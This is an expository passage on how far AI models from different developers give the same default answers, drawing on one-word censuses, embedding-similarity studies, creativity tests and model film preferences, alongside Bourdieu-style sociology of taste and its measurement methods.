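# Shared cultural defaults across AI models and the problem of pluralism

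## Training stages, default answers and the measurement of taste

Large language models built by competing companies in the United States, China and Europe often give the same answer when many would do. For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) sent 105 models the instruction "Pick a word. Reply with one word only", up to eight times each. Of the 816 valid answers, 372 (46%) were "serendipity". The next most common was "apple", with 44, and there were only 122 different words in total.

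It does no harm when models keep answering "serendipity", but the same tendency raises a cultural question when people ask for a film to watch, a brand to buy or a way to word a letter of condolence, because one common answer may suit some people's tastes and values far better than others'. Researchers who work on pluralistic alignment, the aim that AI systems represent and serve people whose values and tastes differ, therefore need to know how strongly models agree and whose taste their answers resemble. To find out, they need some knowledge of how companies train models and some methods from the sociology of taste.

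A shared default is the answer or preference that most models give when the user has specified nothing that would favour it. When Parikh asked for a tree, 95% of the answers were "oak". "Serendipity", at just under half, narrowly misses a strict reading of "most", though no other word came near it. If someone asks for a tree that grows in the Sahara and every model answers "acacia", that does not count as a shared default, because the request explains much of the agreement.

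A pooled figure such as 46% can result from different patterns of behaviour. It could mean that 46% of the models always answer "serendipity" and the rest never do, or that every model gives that answer 46% of the time. Two sums distinguish these cases. Let p(a) be the probability that one model gives answer a, and q(a) the probability that another model does. Two answers from the same model match with probability Σ p(a)², which measures intra-model repetition, the tendency of one model to give similar answers each time. One answer from each model match with probability Σ p(a)q(a), which measures inter-model homogeneity, the tendency of different models to give similar answers to the same request. If one model always answers "oak" and another always answers "elm", each has a repetition score of 1, and their homogeneity score is 0. If both models choose between oak and elm with equal probability,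 all of these scores are one half.

Real models come close to the oak-and-elm case. When Parikh asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for a cheese, it answered "gouda" in all eight runs, while the usual answer across models is "cheddar".

Agreement among models is separate from resemblance to a human group, which can only be measured with data on that group. All the models might agree on an answer that hardly any group of people gives, and a single model might closely match French pensioners or American graduates while differing from every other model.

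### How a model acquires its answers

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Developers collect a very large body of text, cut it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and have the model assign a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. It minimises the average of −log₂ p(next token, given the text before it), where −log₂ p is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 3 bits for one eighth. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer requests. Given "Name a tree", it may well continue with "Name a flower", as a quiz would. What people wrote about trees, films and table manners already shapes its probabilities. If reviewers keep praising a film, praise becomes a likely continuation after the title.

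Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the base model to respond as an assistant. Developers collect example requests with the answers they want, some from paid writers and some from other models, and continue training with the same next-token objective, usually scoring only the answer. These datasets are far smaller than the pretraining text and tend to include only one answer per request. If the examples pair "Name a tree" only with "oak", training makes the model more likely to answer "oak" and less likely to give other correct answers, such as "elm".

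Preference optimization uses pairs of answers to the same request, in which a person or another model has marked one as better. In one common version, developers first fit a reward model, which predicts which answer a rater would prefer, and then use reinforcement learning to make high-reward answers more likely, with a penalty of weight β for drifting away from the fine-tuned model. The optimal model multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the total to 1. Suppose the fine-tuned model answers oak and elm in the ratio 60 to 40. If both answers earn the same reward, the ratio stays the same. If oak's reward is higher by 0.69β, its odds double and the ratio becomes 75 to 25. Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims for the same result without a separate reward model, by adjusting the model's probabilities directly from the marked pairs. Many developers now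 add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, but questions of taste can't be checked this way.

Companies train their models independently in a limited sense. Each large developer runs its own training, from random starting values and on its own selection of data, though community projects often fine-tune somebody else's base model. The selections of data overlap. Jee and Shaw (2026) note in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* that Wikipedia is a documented part of major pretraining corpora. Nearly every assistant also goes through some form of the stages above. Models sometimes train on each other's output as well. A developer can have a rival's model write its fine-tuning examples, and Parikh points out that models train on a web that other models increasingly write.

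For these reasons, agreement among 105 models is weaker evidence than agreement among 105 independent sources. Under a standard statistical correction, n answers with an average correlation of ρ carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) uncorrelated ones. At a hypothetical correlation of 0.2, 105 models would be equivalent to about five independent ones. Many models in Parikh's panel are also closely related, with 58 coming from six product lines.

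### Taste and social position

Sociologists were studying whose taste a given preference resembles long before language models existed. In *Distinction* (1979), Pierre Bourdieu drew on research he had carried out in France between 1963 and 1968 to argue that taste follows social position. People learn what to like, and how to talk about it, at home and at school, and those with high standing have the most influence over what counts as good taste. Bourdieu used the term "cultural capital" for knowledge, manners and tastes that bring social advantage. O’Brien and Ianni (2022), in *New forms of distinction*, describe research in which tastes shared by employer and applicant affected who was hired. Cultural capital does not simply follow wealth. In Bourdieu's account, artists and intellectuals form their own elite, opposed to the economic one.

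Bourdieu displayed the link between taste and social position with correspondence analysis, which turns a table of counts into a map. In an invented survey of 100 lecturers and 100 machinists, each person chooses between opera and country music. Sixty lecturers and 20 machinists choose opera. If occupation made no difference, 40 people in each group would choose it. The lecturers are 20 above that figure and the machinists 20 below. The method divides each gap by the square root of the expected count (20/√40, or about 3.2) so that common and rare items can be compared. It then finds the axes that capture as much of these gaps as possible. The resulting map places lecturers on the same side as opera and machinists on the same side as country music.

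When the data cover dozens of occupations and hundreds of possessions, pastimes and favourite composers, the analyst usually keeps and interprets only the two strongest axes. Bourdieu interpreted his two axes as a group's total capital and the balance between its cultural and economic capital. Later British data show similar clustering. The review *Bourdieu and the Sociology of Music Consumption* reports that people who like jazz also tend to like classical music and to be less keen on hip hop.

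In *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019) object that a flat map assumes everybody competes for a single kind of cultural capital. They cite the sociologist Michèle Lamont, who criticised Bourdieu for dwelling on refinement and neglecting moral distinctions such as honest versus dishonest.

### Counting likes and dislikes

American surveys soon complicated the view that elites keep to high culture. Peterson and Kern (1996), in *Changing Highbrow Taste*, used national surveys from 1982 and 1992 that asked people which kinds of music they liked and which was their favourite. They defined a highbrow as someone who liked both classical music and opera and chose one of the two as favourite. Only 354 of 11,321 respondents met this definition. Peterson and Kern measured omnivorousness, or breadth of taste, by counting how many of eight other genres a respondent liked. They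 classed country, bluegrass, gospel, rock and blues as lowbrow, and easy listening, Broadway musicals and big band as middlebrow.

Highbrows liked an average of 1.74 lowbrow genres in 1982 and 2.23 in 1992, while everyone else's average rose from 1.80 to 2.07. On a longer list of 17 non-elite genres, available only in 1992, highbrows liked an average of 7.49 and everyone else 4.84. Perfect snobs, highbrows who liked nothing from the lower lists, had nearly disappeared, with only thirteen across both years.

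In Peterson and Kern's account, the elite still draw distinctions. Their omnivore is open to appreciating everything without necessarily liking it all, and approaches country music with some knowledge of its history and great performers, whereas a devoted fan identifies with it. O'Brien and Ianni found much the same in interviews with 203 people in cultural jobs. The interviewees disdained snobbery and set themselves apart by how deeply and knowingly they engaged with culture, which counting genres does not measure.

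It also leaves out rejection, which Bourdieu thought essential. He wrote, in a line that Jee and Shaw quote, that tastes are "asserted purely negatively, by the refusal of other tastes". Bryson (1996), in *Anything But Heavy Metal*, therefore counted dislikes. Her data came from the 1993 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, which listed 18 genres and allowed "mixed feelings" as well as like and dislike. She used the number of dislikes as an index of symbolic exclusion, which means marking one's social position by rejecting what other groups like. More educated people had fewer dislikes, contrary to Bourdieu's prediction. But tolerant listeners were still most likely to reject gospel, country, rap and heavy metal, the genres whose fans had the least education. People with racist attitudes were more likely to dislike genres with disproportionately non-white audiences.

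Two invented respondents, Dana and Errol, show why it matters which genres a person rejects. Both give answers for the 18 genres on the 1993 list.

| | Likes (9) | Mixed feelings (5) | Dislikes (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | classical, opera, jazz, folk, big band, bluegrass, R&B, Latin, reggae | Broadway, pop/rock, easy listening, new age, oldies | gospel, country, rap, heavy metal |
| Errol | gospel, country, rap, heavy metal, R&B, Latin, reggae, pop/rock, oldies | big band, bluegrass, folk, jazz, easy listening | classical, opera, Broadway, new age |

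Dana and Errol each like 9 genres and dislike 4, so any study that reports only how broad or how tolerant a taste is would group them together. But Dana dislikes exactly the four genres with the least educated fans, while Errol's dislikes include both of the genres that Peterson and Kern require a highbrow to like.

The benchmark has changed since 1993. Lizardo and Skiles (2016), in *The End of Symbolic Exclusion?*, repeated that year's questions with 2,276 people in 2012. The share who disliked no genre rose from about 5% to about 16%. Among people with at least one dislike, those with a bachelor's degree averaged 4.11 dislikes in 1993, compared with 4.97 for those without. By 2012 the averages were 4.71 and 4.76, so having few dislikes no longer pointed towards American graduates as it had in 1993. The later survey drew on a commercial panel, so sampling could explain part of the change,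 but the distribution of likes kept nearly the same shape, which counts against that explanation.

### Class associations in text

Surveys ask people. Kozlowski and colleagues looked for class in what people had written, using word embeddings. An embedding algorithm gives every word a position in a space of several hundred dimensions and places words near each other if they appear in similar contexts. Directions in that space can carry meaning. The step from "poor" to "rich" runs roughly parallel to the step from "poverty" to "affluence", so the researchers averaged many such steps to obtain one affluence direction:

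d = (1/n) Σ (affluent word − poor word), over n pairs of opposites.

A word's score is the cosine of the angle between its vector and d. The score is positive if the word leans towards affluence, negative if it leans towards poverty, and near zero if it does neither. In a simplified two-dimensional space with d pointing along (1, 0), a word at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8 and a word at (−0.6, 0.8) scores −0.6. In the real embeddings, golf and tennis leaned towards affluence, boxing leaned towards poverty, and baseball and basketball were close to neutral.

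Kozlowski and colleagues compared the scores with ratings from 398 Americans, who placed 59 foods, sports, jobs and other items on a scale from "very working class" to "very upper class". The correlations were between 0.53 and 0.58, depending on the text used to train the embedding, while a gender direction built the same way reached 0.76 to 0.90. A correlation of 0.58 corresponds to about a third of the variation in people's ratings, so the class signal in text is real but fairly imprecise. It is also a small part of what text contains. In a preprint of the same work, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) calculated that the class direction accounts for 0.47% of the variation in word positions.

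Kozlowski and colleagues also divided "class" into separate directions for affluence, cultivated taste, status, education and employment, which do not coincide. In American books of the twentieth century, affluence lay much closer to cultivation and status than to the difference between owners and workers. The researchers concede that a relatively elite "literary public" wrote these books. A program trained on such text can learn to associate golf with money without being told about class, but the associations it learns are those of people who publish.

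### Pairwise choices

To study preferences in language models directly, researchers often show a model two items and require it to choose one. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, converts many such choices into a ranking. It assigns each item i a positive strength s_i and sets

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j).

An item with a strength of 3 should beat an item with a strength of 1 in 3/4, or 75%, of comparisons. Strengths of 30 and 10 would give the same result, because only the ratio matters. An item with a strength of 6 should beat the first item 67% of the time and the second 86% of the time. This is how the fitted strengths predict the results of pairs that nobody has compared.

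To fit the strengths, the computer starts with them all equal and repeatedly replaces each s_i with the item's number of wins divided by the sum, over all its opponents j, of n_ij / (s_i + s_j), where n_ij is the number of times the two met. It stops when the values settle. If one item won 75 of 100 meetings with another, the rule leaves strengths of 3 and 1 unchanged, since 75 / (100/4) = 3 and 25 / (100/4) = 1.

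The formula assumes a single scale, so no set of strengths can represent someone who prefers jazz to rap, rap to opera and opera to jazz. Jee and Shaw, who used the method to rank films with eight language models, found such circular preferences in 3.8% to 12.7% of the triples they could test. Random choices would produce 25%. A single scale therefore summarises those choices reasonably well, but only for one kind of question. Three ways of asking a model what it prefers produced rankings that correlated with one another at about 0.85. Rankings from a prompt asking for a recommendation to a general audience correlated with those at only 0.26 to 0.31.

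Jee and Shaw ran their models at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model return its most probable answer, and three of the eight gave identical answers every time a test pair recurred. For those three, a figure of 75% summarizes an option's wins and losses against many other options. It does not mean that the model would pick opera over jazz three times out of four, as a person might.

A win also doesn't show why the option was chosen. Dana would choose opera over rap because she rejects rap, but someone who enjoys both and likes opera slightly more would make the same choice. Jee and Shaw acknowledge that their design cannot distinguish attraction to one film from aversion to the other. Bryson's data could make this distinction because her respondents answered about each genre separately.

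Developers commonly use the same equation to fit a reward model. The strength of an answer is the exponential of its reward, so the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends on the difference between their rewards. The usual reward model gives each answer a single reward for all raters. If 60% of raters prefer one joke and 40% prefer another, the more popular joke gets a modestly higher reward (by about 0.41), and the information that there are two audiences is lost.

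### Applying the measures to a model

Correspondence analysis, as Bourdieu used it, relies on facts about people that do not come from their tastes, such as an occupation or a diploma, and a model has neither. A researcher can still add a model's answers to a finished map and see which groups they land near, but the position shows only whose tastes the answers resemble. Bourdieu explained people's tastes by the lives they had lived in their social position, and that explanation does not apply to a model. Class can influence a model's answers only through the training texts, the example answers and the raters.

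Counts of likes and dislikes are also harder to interpret for models than for people. A person who reports liking reggae has usually spent some time with it and may have to defend the choice to friends, whereas a model can report the same liking without doing either. Developers also train assistants to suppress explicit value judgements, as Jee and Shaw observe, so direct questions about dislikes tend to produce hedging. Such an assistant could look like the ideal omnivore, making informed and friendly remarks about all 18 genres and scoring zero on Bryson's index. That zero would be weak evidence of tolerance, because Bryson treats rejecting a genre as a way for a group to keep its distance from the genre's audience, and a model belongs to no such group.

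It is unclear how many respondents a model represents. Survey researchers normally ask each person once and study the differences between people. Eight answers from one model all come from the same set of probabilities, so counting them as eight people would inflate the sample. But recording only the most common answer would discard any variety in the model's answers. The same problem affects silicon samples, which are sets of survey answers that a model produces when told to answer as particular people.

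Embeddings are the closest parallel to language models, since both derive from text alone. In *Quantifying Culture from Embeddings to Generation*, Nelson and Einhorn nevertheless distinguish the two. A researcher who trained an embedding on narratives from the nineteenth-century American South knew whose world the text described. Current language models combine languages, periods and communities, and don't correspond to any standpoint a person could have. Nelson and Einhorn ask whether a model that has encoded everyone's culture can still represent the culture of any particular person or group.

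A mixture can be uneven, though. Some groups write far more than others about film, food or manners, and a company's guidelines for writing example answers come from a small number of people. So a model can produce the tastes of a recognisable group even if it has no social position.

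## How far different models give the same answers

The simplest way to measure agreement between models is to count identical answers, which works well if each answer is a single word. Parikh's census used 96 such requests. One was "Pick a word", and the other 95 named a category, such as trees, painters, virtues or car brands. He compared the 78,348 usable answers by exact match after merging plurals and spelling variants, so the result doesn't depend on an embedding or on another model's judgement.

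### Scoring one-word answers

Parikh scores each answer a by its surprisal, which measures how unlikely it is given what all the other models answered:

s(a) = −log₂ p(a), with p(a) = (times the other models gave a + 1) / (number of their answers + number of different answers).

The corrections for small counts barely change the scores of common answers. An answer that half the other models give scores 1 bit, and "oak", which 95% give, scores 0.07. The added 1 keeps a unique answer from scoring infinity. If the other 104 models gave 832 answers and there were 21 different answers in all, a unique one would score log₂ 853, or about 9.7 bits. A model's score is the average over all its answers, so models that mostly give common answers have low scores.

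In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total. "Sahara" accounted for 99% of the deserts, "Orion" for 97% of the constellations and "Toyota" for 94% of the car brands. In the median category, the leading answer made up 58%. Agreement was weakest on virtues, where "honesty" led with 23%, and was also low for reptiles, smells and countries.

Models that did not give the most common answer mostly gave the same alternative. "Mustard" made up 91% of the condiment answers other than "ketchup", and "Tesla" made up 95% of the inventor answers other than "Edison". When Parikh asked an earlier panel of 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were "durian" and 34% "rambutan".

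The leading answers are not simply the most common words. Of the words the models gave, the leading answer was also the most frequent in general text in only 14 of the 96 categories. If models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to word frequency, the leading answer would have averaged 12% of replies instead of 63%. The instruction to use one word does not create the agreement either. When Parikh dropped that instruction, "oak" still made up 95% of the replies about trees, though the favourite painter changed from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh, whose name takes more than one word.

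### Students and models on the same categories

People also tend to name the same few trees, so the census needs a human comparison. Parikh used norms that James Van Overschelde and colleagues published in 2004, for which American undergraduates listed as many members of each category as they could. He took each student's first answer in the 20 categories shared by both studies. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 36% of the students' first answers and 69% of the models' answers. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. When listing trees, 31% of students named "oak" first. When listing fruits, 14% named "orange" first, but it appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers.

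Countries are the clear exception. Two thirds of the students named their own, the United States, which the models named twice in 820 answers.

To separate repetition within models from agreement between them, Parikh counted only each model's most frequent answer in the 14 categories for which he had the full range of human answers. The most common answer accounted for 75% of the models' answers and 34% of the students', so repetition does not explain the gap. At least one student had also given the same answer in 92% of the models' cases. The two tasks differ, and the students came from one country and one generation. A broader human sample would probably have given more varied answers, which would widen the gap.

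### Which models conform most

Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest score, at 1.00 bit, and Microsoft's small model Phi-4 the highest, at 5.30. The other models give Opus 4.5's typical answer about half the time and Phi-4's about one time in 40. Most of the other low-scoring models are standard assistants from large developers, such as Claude Opus 4.7 (1.12), Gemini 3.6 Flash (1.13) and Grok 4.5 (1.17). A developer's country makes little difference. Models from the leading American laboratories averaged 1.54 bits and those from Chinese laboratories 1.59. Community-made models and models with a distinctive persona averaged 2.50.

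Much of the divergence at the top of the ranking comes from random sampling. Parikh repeated the census at temperature 0, although only 58 of the 105 services applied the setting. WizardLM-2 dropped from 3.04 bits to 0.94 and became the most conformist model. Its most likely answers are ordinary, but random sampling produces other answers more often than it does for most models. Phi-4 fell by about 2 bits and still ranked as the most divergent.

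Reasoning before answering also makes models more conventional. For 25 models that let the user switch reasoning off, the average score was 1.54 bits with normal settings and 2.10 without reasoning.

### Similarity scores for longer answers

Exact matching doesn't work for answers that are sentences long, because the same idea can be worded in many ways. In *Are all LLMs the same?*, Kayser-Bril (2025) avoided this problem by asking ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok for 200 dates in world history and comparing only the dates. On average, two ChatGPT lists shared 18 events per 100, while a ChatGPT list and a Gemini list shared 14. It is hard to tell whether 14 is high without lists written by people for comparison. The count also does not measure shared omissions, such as the fall of Angkor, which never appeared among some 70,000 events, although the fall of Rome appeared hundreds of times.

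Most researchers instead use embedding similarity, the cosine between the vectors representing two whole answers, which has a maximum of 1. In the best-known study of this kind, *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) assembled Infinity-Chat, a set of about 26,000 open-ended requests from real users, some with human ratings of the answers. For each of 100 requests, they collected 50 answers from each of 25 models, 125,000 in all. They sampled at temperature 1.0, which leaves a model's probabilities unchanged, but chose each token only from the most likely ones that together make up 90% of the probability.

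In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues also measured answers to unrelated requests, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Some models returned identical text.

The most famous example in *Artificial Hivemind* is the request "Write a metaphor involving time". Jiang and colleagues mapped the answers in two dimensions and found one large group that compared time to a river and a smaller one that compared it to a weaver.

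### A stricter baseline

Two people's answers to the same request will also be more alike than their answers to different requests. Infinity-Chat, for example, includes a request for a blurb about an invented religion and a question about what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that if models' answers to the same request are more alike than answers to different requests, this shows only that the models stayed on topic. Jiang and colleagues have since added a note to their figure captions that random pairs are not a matched baseline.

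Schaeffer and colleagues wanted to know how similar two answers to the same request are when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Jiang and colleagues shared answers from 43 models with them, and they separated the ideas in two ways. For 50 requests, they grouped the answers with a clustering algorithm and counted two answers from different groups as expressing different ideas. For each of 15 requests, Claude Fable 5 labelled the main idea of 100 answers.

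| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, as Jiang and colleagues reported | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, according to clustering | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, according to labels | 54% | 20% |

Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas pass the similarity threshold of 0.8. Two different metaphors about time share a topic, a language, a length and a chatty register, and the embedding reflects all of these as well as the idea. A pair with the same idea has a higher similarity than a pair with different ideas only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Under clustering, the typical similarity of pairs with different ideas ranged from 0.26 for one request to 0.90 for another, so no single threshold can mean the same thing for every request.

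Some of the effect remains, since all pairs pass 0.8 about 1.9 times as often as the different-idea pairs from clustering (61/32) and 3.1 times as often as those from the labels (61/20). These ratios are rough, because the figures in the top row come from a different set of models and from a sampling method designed to increase variety. The stricter baseline could also be too strict. Schaeffer and colleagues built it from models' answers, so any style that all models share when writing about a topic counts as part of the baseline and not as homogeneity. Only human answers to the same requests could settle this. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

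Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers to each request and counted how many models had produced them. The average was about 8, which they compared with the 1 expected if each model gave only its own kind of answer. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 models, since each of the 25 has a 12.5% chance of being absent (25 × 0.875 ≈ 21.9). The average of 8 is therefore closer to the figure for complete separation between models than to the figure for complete mixing.

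### Rivers and weavers

The dispute about the time metaphors is over how many groups there are, and "river" is by far the most common metaphor in both sides' data. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had Claude Fable 5 note what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The percentages total more than 100 because some models offered several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, the river's share was 85.1%. In 2,150 answers from the older models, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%.

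Yet clustering algorithms divided the newer answers into far more than two groups. One method found between 22 and 41 groups for each topic it was tried on. This is compatible with the river's dominance, because the answers included 49 different statements about the river, and a cluster in an embedding need not correspond to an idea.

Models also agree unusually often about time. Schaeffer and colleagues tested eleven other topics, and the most common idea accounted for 68% of sampled answers about time but only about 24% of those about hope, food or beauty. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and the metaphor data alone can't rule out that the models' preference for this comparison accurately reflects human writing.

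### People and models on creativity tests

Models have been properly compared with people on one kind of request, creative tasks. Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave 22 models and 102 people the same three creativity tests in *We're Different, We're the Same*, which PNAS Nexus published in 2026 as *Large language models are homogeneously creative*. The Alternative Uses Test asks for creative uses of an everyday object, such as a fork. In Forward Flow, the participant starts from a given word and keeps writing down the next word that comes to mind. The Divergent Association Task asks for ten words as unrelated to each other as possible.

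Wenger and Kenett used only seven models in the main analysis, each from a different developer, so that closely related models would not inflate the agreement. They measured the distance between answers as 1 minus their cosine similarity, so lower values mean more similar answers.

| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
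| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The people answered the same questions as the models, so a shared topic can't explain the difference. Similar sentence structure might explain it, so Wenger and Kenett repeated the analysis of the Alternative Uses Test with only one-word answers. The gap narrowed but remained, with a distance of 0.708 between models and 0.850 between people. A system prompt that demanded bold and original answers, and promised $200 for the highest score, raised the distance between models from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human figure.

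Judged one at a time, the models' answers were about as original as the people's, slightly more so on two tests and slightly less on the third. The lack of variety shows only when one compares several models. Wenger and Kenett recruited the people online, and some may have used a chatbot, but that would have made the human answers look more alike. Earlier studies, done in person before chatbots were common, found roughly the same variety in people's answers. The main weakness is that these tests call for short lists, while most people ask assistants for something else. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

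### Content, wording and format

Embedding similarity leaves out much of what makes two texts seem alike to a reader. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had eight people rate 90 pairs of answers from Infinity-Chat, with three ratings for each pair. The rank correlation between embedding similarity and the raters' judgement of shared meaning was 0.417. Matching answers sentence by sentence, with the same embedding model, raised it to 0.606. The correlation between embedding similarity and judgements of form was 0.140, too weak to distinguish from zero. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.852, but raters gave it 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

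Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 25 separate measures. They used 279 requests and at least 30 answers per model to each. For every measure they calculated the average distance between two answers from the same model (D_intra), between answers from different models to the same request (D_inter), and between random pairs from the whole collection (D_random). They combined the three in a normalized similarity:

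N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra).

N is 1 if another model's answer is as close to a model's first answer as that model's second answer is, and 0 if it is no closer than a random answer. For embeddings, N = (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.905, the highest of the 25 scores.

| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
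| Sentence-by-sentence content | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Use of lists | 0.072 | 0.161 | 0.368 | 0.700 |
| Longest shared word sequence (ROUGE-L) | 0.736 | 0.822 | 0.910 | 0.505 |
| Shared short phrases (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Use of headers | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Type of opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |
| Type of closing | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

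Qiu and colleagues sum this up as models saying "similar things in different words". A user who switches assistants will get much the same content with a different opening, closing and layout.

The size of N is hard to interpret because random pairs mostly answer different requests, a weakness Schaeffer and colleagues also found in the original Hivemind comparison. Measured by embedding distance, answers from different models are 1.7 times as far apart as answers from the same model (0.176/0.101), yet N is still above 0.9 because the random distance is so large. If the random distance were 0.30, about what Schaeffer and colleagues measured between different ideas with another embedding model, N would be (0.30 − 0.176) / (0.30 − 0.101), or 0.62. Openings have the reverse problem because they depend little on the request, so those from two different models are almost as far apart as a random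 pair, whatever the question. Qiu and colleagues recommend treating N as a relative ranking.

They also followed two openly documented training pipelines, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through successive stages. The embedding distance between the two fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after direct preference optimization, and to 0.164 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Sentence content and wording also became more similar. But the two models acquired distinctive layout habits during fine-tuning, and by the last stage they differed more in their headers, openings and closings, though less in how densely they used lists. Preference training brought the content of longer answers closer together, whereas in Parikh's one-word test the largest step towards the common answer came with supervised fine-tuning. Both pipelines come from the Allen Institute for AI, so they provide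 limited evidence about competing companies.

### Whether agreement is growing

Two studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other on whether newer models agree more. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They divided the release dates into nine successive periods and measured the embedding distance between models from different providers within each period. The distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the Alternative Uses Test, and from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on 100 Infinity-Chat requests. To prevent large model families from dominating, they redrew the sample 1,000 times with one model per family in each period, and the trend was downward every time.

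Qiu and colleagues compared releases from 2024, 2025 and 2026 in five families of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Differences between models changed significantly on 21 of 25 measures and grew on 14 of those. Differences in closings grew most, by 169%. Over the same period, individual models became more repetitive on 17 of the 22 measures that changed.

Both studies found that embedding distance between models fell, by 10.0% in Qiu and colleagues' data. That is the only measure the studies share, and Qiu and colleagues base their opposite conclusion on their other measures. Some of those concern layout and phrasing, where models can grow apart without offering new ideas. Their sentence-by-sentence comparison of content is stronger evidence, because it matched raters' judgments of meaning better than whole-answer embeddings did. The distance between models on that measure grew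 by 9.6%. Part of that growth may reflect length, since differences in length grew by 31.5% and a long answer contains sentences that have no counterpart in a short one.

The results also depend on which models were compared. Patel and colleagues included the large commercial assistants, while the five families in the other comparison are small open models. Qiu and colleagues also ran hybrid models with reasoning switched off. Parikh's results suggest that switching it off makes answers less conventional. Since this mainly affects recent releases, it may have made the newest models look more distinct than they are in normal use.

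The study by Patel and colleagues collected only one answer per model to each request, so it cannot show whether models also became more repetitive. Its largest fall, 0.10, is on the Alternative Uses Test, where each list of uses counts as a single text. A common list format could account for some of that fall but is unlikely to explain all of it, because Wenger and Kenett found that a prompt which produced wordier lists reduced the distance between models by about 0.03. On the Infinity-Chat requests, which are closer to everyday use, the fall is only about 0.02.

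Parikh's one-word answers, which avoid embeddings, show no general trend either. Across 58 models from six major providers, later releases were somewhat more conformist (a correlation of −0.27 between release order and surprisal). When he compared small models only with small models and flagships only with flagships, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which could easily be chance. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen did become more conformist. Claude did too at first, with surprisal falling to 1.00 bit for Opus 4.5, but this partly reversed, and Sonnet 5.5 was at 1.98 bits.

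## Which films, brands and music videos models prefer

People differ in whether they mostly watch critically admired films or box-office hits. Jee and Shaw tested which kind models would choose.

### Acclaimed films against commercial hits

Jee and Shaw measured critical acclaim by the ranking of 1,000 films on *They Shoot Pictures, Don't They?*, a website that combines decades of critics' lists and ballots. They measured commercial success by Box Office Mojo's ranking of films by worldwide revenue. Forty of their 200 films appear in both rankings (acclaimed hits), 80 only in the critics' ranking (obscure acclaimed films) and 80 only in the revenue ranking (unacclaimed hits). The three sets differ in their number of votes and their ratings on IMDb, a database where users score films out of ten.

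| | Films | In English | Median IMDb votes | Median IMDb rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acclaimed hits | 40 | 37 | 1,242,591 | 8.30 |
| Obscure acclaimed films | 80 | 12 | 26,432 | 7.81 |
| Unacclaimed hits | 80 | 69 | 312,582 | 6.98 |

The typical unacclaimed hit has about twelve times as many votes as the typical obscure acclaimed film. If models favoured whatever people write about most, they would pick the hits.

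In each comparison, the model saw two titles with their years, in random order, and had to answer "A" or "B" to show which it preferred. Each of the eight models made 20,000 choices, 4,000 in each of five runs. The table shows how often the models chose the first kind of film.

| Model | Obscure acclaimed film v. unacclaimed hit | Acclaimed hit v. obscure acclaimed film | Acclaimed hit v. unacclaimed hit |
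|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.8% | 52.7% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 70.3% | 60.8% | 89.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.7% | 48.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.6% | 50.6% | 79.9% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.1% | 41.2% | 89.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 77.1% | 58.6% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Plus | 79.7% | 41.9% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Turbo | 66.3% | 46.3% | 76.6% |

All eight models favoured obscure acclaimed films over unacclaimed hits. The advantage would probably have been larger with random pairs, because after the first round the procedure mostly matched films of similar strength. Jee and Shaw had also expected acclaimed hits to beat obscure acclaimed films, but the models split on this.

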